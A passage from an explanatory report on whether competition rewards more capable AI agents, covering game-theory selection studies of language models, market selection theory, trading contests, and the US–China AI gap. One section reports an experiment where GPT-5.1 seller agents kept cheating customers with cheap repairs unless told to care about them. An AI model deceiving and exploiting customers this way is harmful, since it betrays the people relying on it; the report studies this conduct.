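Tewolde and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of capability because their population mixes models of clearly different strength. It contains Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models (GPT-4o from May 2024 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model). The models played four games in which individual and collective interests conflict: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

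Every combination of models played three times. Tewolde and colleagues then used the average payoffs to run 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, starting each model with an equal share of the population. They did this first for the plain games and then for games with added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

One such rule adds a mediator, which plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other agent plays for itself, delegating and defecting earn the same, because the mediator defects. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better.

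Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Each agent designed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on which to use. The table gives each model's average payoff while all models had equal shares, on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. Repetition means that the same agents played each other many times.

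| | No added rules | Repetition | Mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Average before selection** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
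| **Average after selection** | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without added rules, all the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it. Selection then eliminated it from the population, and the average payoff fell. The small Qwen model did as well as Gemini with reasoning, because always defecting takes no skill.

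When a rule made cooperation worthwhile, the same selection process raised payoffs instead of lowering them. Models that failed to cooperate earned less and their share of the population shrank, while the average payoff rose almost to the level of full cooperation. Selection for high individual payoffs therefore doesn't have to leave a population worse off, even if every agent is selfish.

GPT-4o came last in all four columns, which fits the claim that stronger models displace weaker ones. But the order of the four stronger entries depended on the rules. With a mediator, Claude nearly matched the best model, but with contracts it came second to last. Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to Claude sometimes being too generous, a weakness that mattered less once selection had reduced the number of defectors. Gemini earned more than 1 with contracts, which an agent can do by exploiting cooperators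 or by receiving payments from other agents. Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's results. Some of these averages are very uncertain. For example, Claude's payoff with contracts has a standard error of 0.29.

Early success didn't always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all models had equal shares of the population, but the second-lowest at the end of the simulation. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning drove out the other three models, including Qwen. Qwen's fitness depended on how common each model was, and it fell behind as the mix of opponents changed.

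The rules also affect how much a model loses by being weak. Tewolde and colleagues found that one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate, so a weak agent could benefit from a contract written by a stronger one. Agents nearly always accepted the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen delegated less reliably to the winning mediator. This helps explain why the average payoff before selection was higher with contracts than with a mediator.

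When agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record, Qwen had the highest average payoff of the six models. Cooperation was much rarer under this rule, and the researchers couldn't calculate the effects of selection because payoffs depended on whole sequences of partners.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows that selection can favour a model for a habit that has little to do with skill. In its game, six players had to contribute a total of 120 units over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. They would reach the target exactly if each contributed 2 per round. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. All players faced the same risk, so a player who contributed less than the others could expect to keep more. The winning model changed with the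 size of the population, and selection favoured Qwen in a population of six. But when six copies of Qwen played together, they reached the target in only 2% of games.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose groups always reached the target when they played alone, won in larger populations at moderate and high risk. The winner could also change if the researchers left one of the five models out of the calculation, so a model's success under selection depends partly on its competitors.

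### A test of capability that is still missing

The table compares the designs.

| Study | What varies | What selection acts on | Who grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | The model that makes up each society | Strategies within one model's society | No model could displace another, though Claude's society did best |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Model generation and length of matches | Models and simple programs | The Bayesian program in all four long-match tournaments, Gemini above all in the shortest matches |
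| Zúñiga Bolívar | Model, prompt, noise and starting mixture | Attitudes that one model wrote | Usually cooperative or neutral strategies, except with noise and an aggressive majority |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Game and group size | Pairs of model and attitude | Selfish agents in large groups, with a different leading model in different games |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Rules of the game | Six models, including two weaker ones | Newer models at GPT-4o's expense, in an order that depended on the rules |
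| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | Risk and population size | Five models from different companies | Qwen in a single group, Gemini in larger populations at moderate and high risk |

None of these studies isolates capability and follows it through many generations of new games. Tewolde and colleagues' models differ in age, company and style of play as well as strength. A cleaner test would use a small, a medium and a large model from the same company and model generation, with the same instructions. It would start with a few strong agents in one version and equal numbers of each type in another, since a type may succeed when it is common but fail when it is rare. It would also deduct the cost of running each model from its payoffs and, like *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, include a version in which payoffs don't affect growth.

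The test would need many runs. Suppose that six of 12 agents in a Moran process are strong and have a 5% fitness advantage. They take over with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+1.05^{-6}} \approx 57\%,$$

compared with 50% if they have no advantage. Detecting that difference reliably (with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 370 runs. With a 20% advantage, the strong agents take over about 75% of the time and about 30 runs are enough. A single run, as in each condition of Payne and Alloui-Cros's main experiment, can reveal only a very large advantage.

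Researchers can run hundreds of simulations with little compute if they measure the payoffs once and reuse them, as both Zúñiga Bolívar and Tewolde and colleagues did. But this assumes that an agent plays the same way whatever happens to the population. A capable agent that could see the results of earlier generations might change its strategy as its rivals disappeared, and its owner might rewrite its instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros had the models play new matches in every phase, which allows some of these changes but takes far more compute. No new strategies appeared in their tournaments either, unlike in the *Digital Red Queen* experiments, where a language model kept writing new programs to beat the old ones.

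The choice of game may matter as much as the number of runs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, current models would probably all defect, so their shares of a mixed population would change only by chance. A game where skill matters more, such as one where agents design contracts, would give a stronger model more chance to outperform the others and would give weaker models something to copy.

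## Whether competitive markets reward the more capable agent

A simulation of selection needs a rule that turns payoffs into copies. Financial markets already have such a rule, because traders reinvest their profits. Economists have argued since the 1950s that reinvestment should gradually move wealth to the traders who judge the market best, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) credits it to Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953). Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider the attribution to Friedman a mistake.

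### Why wealth should move to better forecasters

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a version of the hypothesis for complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. A trader's survival in such a market depends only on patience and beliefs. Among equally patient traders, wealth moves to those with more accurate beliefs.

Suppose that an event happens each day with probability 0.6, and that traders can buy tickets that pay out if it happens and tickets that pay out if it doesn't. Traders who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible should divide it between the two according to their beliefs. A trader who correctly believes 0.6 bets 60% on the event and 40% against it, while one who believes 0.5 bets half each way. Both pay the same prices. When the event happens, the accurate trader's wealth therefore grows by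 a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 relative to the other's, and when it doesn't, the factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between their wealth grows each day by

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020.$$

The accurate trader's relative wealth doubles about every 34 days, so its share of total wealth grows from 1% to 99% in about 456 days. Because of luck, there is still an 18% chance after 100 days that the accurate trader has a smaller share than it started with, and this chance falls to 1% only after about 500 days.

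The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55 if they are equally rich and approaches 0.6 as the accurate trader gains most of the wealth. But selection can't make the market more accurate than its best trader. If the two traders believed 0.5 and 0.55, the one who believed 0.55 would end up with nearly all the wealth, and the price would approach 0.55 instead of the correct 0.6.

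In the theorem, markets reward only part of strategic capability. Traders forecast events and take prices as given, so none of them gains by anticipating or misleading other traders.

Real traders also have to learn the probabilities as they go. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare two ways of doing so. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate probabilities and shifts weight to those that fit the results. A no-regret learner has no list and keeps adjusting its bets towards whatever would have earned the most so far. An agent's regret is the gap between the logarithm of its wealth and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For two agents who start equally rich,

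$$\ln\frac{\text{wealth of A}}{\text{wealth of B}} = \text{regret of B} - \text{regret of A}.$$

If A's regret after $T$ days is $\ln T$ and B's is $2\ln T$, then A is $T$ times as rich as B. Computer scientists would normally call both agents successful because each one's average daily regret falls towards zero, but B loses nearly all its market share.

A Bayesian whose list of candidate probabilities includes the true one drives out no-regret learners. If the list misses the true probability, even slightly, the Bayesian eventually loses to them, but this can take a long time. A Bayesian who settles on 0.61 when the truth is 0.6 would take about 3,300 trading days, or 13 years, to lose half its wealth relative to a trader who knew the truth. Small mistakes therefore matter less in practice than the theorem suggests, unless rounds are very short. Easley and colleagues also propose a strategy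 that bets like the Bayesian but switches to the no-regret strategy if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

### When the less accurate trader wins

Patience can outweigh accuracy. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

$$s = \ln\beta - I,$$

where $\beta$ measures patience and $I$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. In their simplest example, $\beta$ is the share of wealth that a trader reinvests in each round. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes. A belief of 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 has an $I$ of 0.020. If the accurate trader reinvests 95% of its wealth and the less accurate one reinvests 98%, the less accurate trader has the higher index, and its relative wealth doubles about every 63 rounds. An owner who takes profits out of a very good agent can lose market share to the more patient owner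 of a worse one.

The theorem can also fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. An agent might predict very well whether a small private company's next product will sell, but it can't profit directly from that prediction if nobody offers a bet on it. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets traders' attitudes to risk can affect who survives, so wealth doesn't necessarily go to those with the most accurate beliefs.

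Economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs noise traders. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues explain why better-informed traders may not drive them out. Someone who buys an underpriced share can still lose money if noise traders become more pessimistic before the price recovers. This risk discourages informed traders from betting heavily against noise traders. Noise traders can even earn higher returns than informed traders because they hold more of the risky asset.

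*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), by De Long and colleagues, presents a model in which noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary can end up with most of the wealth. Suppose that a share is equally likely to rise 20% or fall 10% in each round. A cautious trader who understands this risk keeps half its money in the share and half in cash, so the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of 0.022 per round. A trader who underestimates the risk puts everything into the share, and the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of 0.038. At those rates, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the cautious trader's doubles about every 42 rounds. De Long and colleagues assumed that noise traders don't affect prices, which is hard to believe if those traders own most of the market.

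A worse trader can also survive in other ways. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* describes a complete market where lucky traders become richer than smart ones. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the replicator equation, and the outcome depends on how each type of trader affects the other's returns and how much friction each faces when trading.

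### A race for millionths of a second

High-frequency traders often compete for profits from news that everyone receives at almost the same moment. Suppose a firm in London is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when a price change in Chicago makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and other firms try to buy before it can. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a buyer whose message arrives first gains a penny at the seller's expense.

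Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the race for speed among trading firms results from badly designed markets. Some firm profits from each trading opportunity even if all firms have the same equipment, so each can gain by becoming slightly faster than the rest, however fast they all already are. As firms got faster, the opportunities lasted for less time, but the profit from each one stayed about the same.

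Trading firms have been in an arms race over speed, in the strict sense of the term. They have bought microwave links between cities, fibre-optic cables across oceans, and space next to exchanges and even on the exchanges' roofs. In about a decade, they went from usually measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths and sometimes billionths.

Ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed, so researchers couldn't see who lost these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including those that arrived too late. The table gives its main results. The shares of races won and lost cover the whole sample, and the other figures cover the 100 largest companies.

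| | |
|---|---|
| Races per company per day | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races that the top six firms won | 82% |
| Races that the top six firms lost | 87% |

The margins are so small that in about 4% of races the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. The top six firms account for an even larger share of the losses than of the wins, so their dominance seems to come more from entering nearly every race than from winning an unusually large proportion of those they enter.

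Firms outside the fastest few have largely stopped competing on speed. They did only 20% of the buying and selling at outdated prices but posted 58% of the outdated offers. The fastest firms have pulled away from the rest of the market but keep racing one another, because the others can soon match any lead one of them gains.

Investors pay for the races because a firm that may lose money on outdated offers makes up for it by widening the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, though they extrapolated this figure from one exchange in 2015. Automation has made trading cheaper overall, but most of the savings seem to date from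 the 1990s and early 2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price. In the earlier example, the seller would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid one another in the same auction, which would push the price towards £10.01 and leave almost no profit from the outdated offer. Being five millionths of a second faster would help only if the news arrived in the last five millionths of a second before an auction, about one time in 20,000. Traders could still profit by judging a share's value better than others.

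### Why a slower retailer may not want to catch up

Online retailers also differ in how fast they can react, but speed has quite different consequences there. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that market. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. The fastest retailers quickly followed price changes by slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

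A price cut attracts fewer customers if a faster rival will immediately respond with its own cut. The slower retailer therefore has less reason to cut its price, and the faster one can charge more than usual while still being cheaper. Suppose that two retailers have no costs and that each sells

$$12 - (\text{own price}) + 0.8 \times (\text{rival's price})$$

units. The table compares what happens when both choose their prices at the same moment with what happens when one always reacts to the other.

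| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each retailer, if they choose together | 10.00 | 100 |
| Slower retailer | 12.35 | 104 |
| Faster retailer | 10.94 | 120 |

Both retailers earn more when their technology is unequal, at their customers' expense. The faster retailer gains most, so the market does reward better technology. But if the slower retailer caught up, its profit would fall from 104 to 100. Brown and MacKay find the same incentive in their own model, where retailers that can choose how often to change their prices end up with different speeds. A firm that falls behind in a market like this may not want to race.

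Brown and MacKay fitted a model of all five retailers to their data and estimated that the retailers' algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where all five set prices at the same time. In the model, profits rose most for retailers with better technology. These estimates depend on the model, and the observed price differences may partly have other causes, such as customers' preference for a particular retailer. The sample is also small, with only five retailers selling one type of medicine.

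Prices don't necessarily return to competitive levels when retailers have equal technology. If every retailer uses an algorithm that reacts to its rivals' prices, prices in the model can be as high as a cartel's, without any agreement between the retailers. Simple pricing rules can also produce extreme prices. Brown and MacKay mention a book on Amazon for which one seller always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. The price rose by about 27% each time both had adjusted, until it reached nearly $24 million.

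### Language models in live markets

In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models traded cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Each began with $10,000 and received the same instructions and market data. According to figures from the firm's founder, reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at over 62%, compared with 59% in ForkLog's figures.

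The ranking depended on when the contest stopped. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek led after nine days with $22,031, but it then lost more than half of that. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports the results of a different test, which lasted six weeks. Models from four companies took part in both, though perhaps not in the same versions.

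| | Alpha Arena | HKU Business School |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22%, first | Nearly +10%, first |
| DeepSeek | +5%, second | −15%, last |
| Claude | −42%, third | A substantial loss |
| GPT | −59%, last | About break-even |

Qwen won both tests, which may reflect skill. But the winner of the first test would also win the second by luck alone up to about one time in eight, since at least eight models took part. The results for DeepSeek and GPT changed completely between the tests.

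*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on live prices for American shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Models with high LMArena ratings did not trade better, though some models appeared to use new information well. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, language models often earned more than an investor who bought and held the same asset. But the best model depended on the trading software around it. One program did best with GPT-4.1 and another with GPT-4o.

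All these tests are limited because each day of a live market happens only once. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) therefore replayed three periods of the American stock market: a rally, a slow decline, and a crash followed by a recovery. Six models from four companies traded shares in 56 large companies across 91 runs, deciding what to buy and sell after every fifth trading day. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. If results roughly follow a bell curve, reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points between two models would take about 83 runs of each, even in a single market.

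Wang also separated skill from risk. Part of an agent's return comes from holding shares at all, or from favouring types of shares that happened to do well. The rest, which investors call alpha, could come from choosing the right companies. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and in the typical run, 78% of the return came from the kinds of risk the agent had taken. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, but in tests with two of the models, they earned just as much without seeing the headlines. The agents did follow instructions reliably. Telling an agent to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky reduced its holdings of shares by 30 percentage points.

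Earlier tests may have found skill where there was none. Many of them match news to prices by date, so an agent trading at the 4 p.m. closing price may see a headline from 4:05. Wang tested the effect with a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when headlines arrived at the right time. Models may also remember past share prices from their training data. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to guess how individual shares had moved in 2022 without any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

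Wang tested only small and medium-sized models, so a leading model might do better, but it would still have to identify something that the price doesn't already reflect. In a trading contest, each model competes mainly against the whole market, including professional firms, and the models' own trades were too small to affect prices much. A model could therefore be far more capable than the other five and still earn no more.

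Investors who choose agents by their returns may also reward risk-taking rather than skill. In a rising market, the agent with the largest fraction of its money in shares will usually have the highest return. If people keep moving their money to last year's winner, riskier agents can become more common without being better at choosing shares, much as noise traders can in De Long and colleagues' model.

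### A few sellers can take the market without being better

Markets can become concentrated even when every agent is equally capable. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) gave copies of GPT-5.1 the roles of four sellers and four customers. Like car mechanics, the sellers knew what service a customer needed when the customer didn't. Erlei and Meub ran most versions of the experiment 15 times, for 16 rounds each time. More customers took part and prices were lower than in an earlier experiment with people, but a few sellers took a much larger share of the business.

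The customers focused on how low the prices were and mostly ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. Suppose that half of customers have a big problem and half a small one. A full repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A customer gains 10 if the repair works. The first seller charges 7 for the full repair and 3 for the cheap one, so it earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. The second also charges 3 for the cheap repair but only 5 for the full one. It would lose 1 on every full repair, so it always does the cheap one. After paying for the repair, customers gain 5 on average from the first seller and only 2 from the second, but a customer that compares price lists will choose the second.

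The sellers kept cheating throughout the 16 rounds unless Erlei and Meub told them to care about customers as well. Letting customers recognise sellers they had used before had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. But competition pushed prices down, so the sellers did not make large profits from their skill at exploiting customers.

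## Whether a developer's lead grows or shrinks

A developer's lead is the gap between its best model and the next developer's, measured in capability or in months. Winning a live trading test did not make the winning model more capable, but a developer can use the revenue from a successful model to buy more chips and hire more researchers, and so build a better one. But capability also spreads to followers, a process called diffusion, through published research, staff who change jobs, released models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

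### A simple model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration. Let $G$ be the leader's advantage over a single follower, in points on a capability index. Self-reinforcement gives the leader an extra $a$ points a year for every point it is ahead. Diffusion lets the follower recover $d$ points a year for every point it is behind. The leader also gains $b$ points a year from a constant advantage in resources, such as more chips. Then

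$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a-d)\,G + b.$$

Progress that both developers make at the same rate doesn't appear, because it leaves the gap unchanged.

If diffusion is stronger than self-reinforcement, the gap settles at $b/(d-a)$, where the follower recovers each year what the leader gains. With equal resources, $b$ is zero, so the gap closes. If self-reinforcement is stronger, the gap grows faster and faster. Each case in the table starts with a gap of 9 points.

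| | $a$ | $d$ | $b$ | After 1 year | After 3 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leader has more resources | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Same, with less diffusion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 9 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 18 |
| Same, with more self-reinforcement too | 0.9 | 0.7 | 9 | 21.0 | 53.4 | No limit |

A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely without pulling away. The final gap also becomes very sensitive to $a$ as $a$ approaches $d$. In the second row, raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.7 would double the final gap to 18 points, and raising it to 1.1 would increase the gap to 90.

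### What a lead pays for

The simplest way a developer's lead can reinforce itself is through money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for the next models. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies. Revenue and spending differ greatly between developers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of those Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

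Research is the other main loop. Better training algorithms produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. The condition is

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{(return to research effort)}\\ &\times \text{(effect of capability on research effort)}\\ &\times \text{(effect of better algorithms on capability)} > 1,\end{aligned}$$

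where each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

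A loop at about 60% of the required strength can still matter a great deal, because each improvement leads to another that is 0.6 times as large. If the strength stayed constant, the total would be $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$ times the original improvement. At 80%, it would be five times. Small errors in estimating the loop's strength therefore matter more as the loop gets closer to sustaining itself. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, call their calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

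Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still wrote that month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Amodei's statement is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because self-improvement can start long before it is strong enough to sustain itself.

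For a lead to grow, the loop also has to help the leader more than its followers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Amodei, who wrote that year that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If each extra point makes research 9% more productive and each developer uses only its own model, a developer 9 points ahead is 2.2 times as productive at research as its follower ($1.09^9$). But a follower that can subscribe to the leader's model gets much of the same help, so the leader benefits most if it keeps its best research model to itself.

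Access to chips could limit how much a better model helps its developer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, automation would favour the developers who already have the most compute. Attempts to measure how far research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

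The gains may also be narrow or temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that agents will find it easier to improve prompts and the software around a model than to improve pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Testing whether a change to pre-training works at full scale is slow and expensive. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of the hardware's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A leader might therefore pull ahead quickly for a few months, then slow down while its followers make the same improvements.

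### Frequent changes at the top

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, which compiles the index. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader between early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and about June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

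Some of the top-scoring models in Epoch AI's table replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in October 2025, and its GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex in March 2026. A company that kept replacing its own best model would produce equally short periods at the top, even if no rival ever caught up.

The leading American developers were still close in November 2026. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. Fable and Astra were level on the ECI. This resembles the equal-resources case in the model, with each new release briefly putting one company ahead. It doesn't prove that the companies learn much from one another, because developers with similar amounts of money, chips and talent could stay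 level anyway.

### The American lead over China

The best Chinese model on the same index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had ranked third in the world in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed its method during the autumn, which slightly lowered Chinese models' relative position, so the November gap isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

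Followers seem to catch up and fall back in cycles. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a frontier developer jumping ahead with a new method, which others then work out and copy. The measured gap will therefore be much larger just after a frontier release than just before one. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive generation.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, but it covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't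 show that the overall lag grew after May. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said that an American and British government assessment also put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

These lags are uncertain. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the ECI in June 2026, a level American models had passed seven months earlier. But Epoch AI's margin of error puts GLM-5.2's score anywhere from about 149 to 160. American models passed 149 in August 2025 and 160 in April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from two to ten months. Errors that affect all models alike would narrow that range. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. If followers do this more than leaders, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

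Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models much lower, at 2.7%, based on LMArena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 in March (The Next Web, 2026). The percentage means little, because only the difference between two ratings matters. Under the Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Most everyday questions may be too easy to show which model is better.

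A lead can also stay the same in months while growing in ECI points. The top ECI score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lead is 9 points. If progress became twice as fast, the same seven-month lead would be 19 points.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two measures of a developer's lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published estimates nearly always give the backward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did, which it may not do if it has fewer chips.

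ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, describes how the Institute for Progress, a think tank, tries to explain the gap between American and Chinese AI. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, the institute estimates that this difference should put China about 13 months behind. It estimates that distillation halves that lag to about six and a half months, which is close to the gap that 80,000 Hours and Epoch AI report.

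A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, and that better algorithms make each chip about 3.5 times as useful. Together, that is a factor of about 11.6 a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips but equally good algorithms is then behind by

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 16}{\ln 11.6} \approx 13.6 \text{ months.}$$

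This calculation assumes that the follower already knows the leader's best algorithms, so the follower would be further behind if algorithms spread slowly. It also shows why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if it puts the follower 13 months behind, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Recovering six and a half months therefore takes two doublings, or four times as many chips.

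ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer than the gap between public models, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It also suspects that China gains more than six and a half months from "drafting", which means following the leader closely, as cyclists do to save energy. A follower can distill the leader's models, buy older training data and practice tasks for much less than the leader paid, or copy methods that the leader has shown to work.

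### How distillation helps followers

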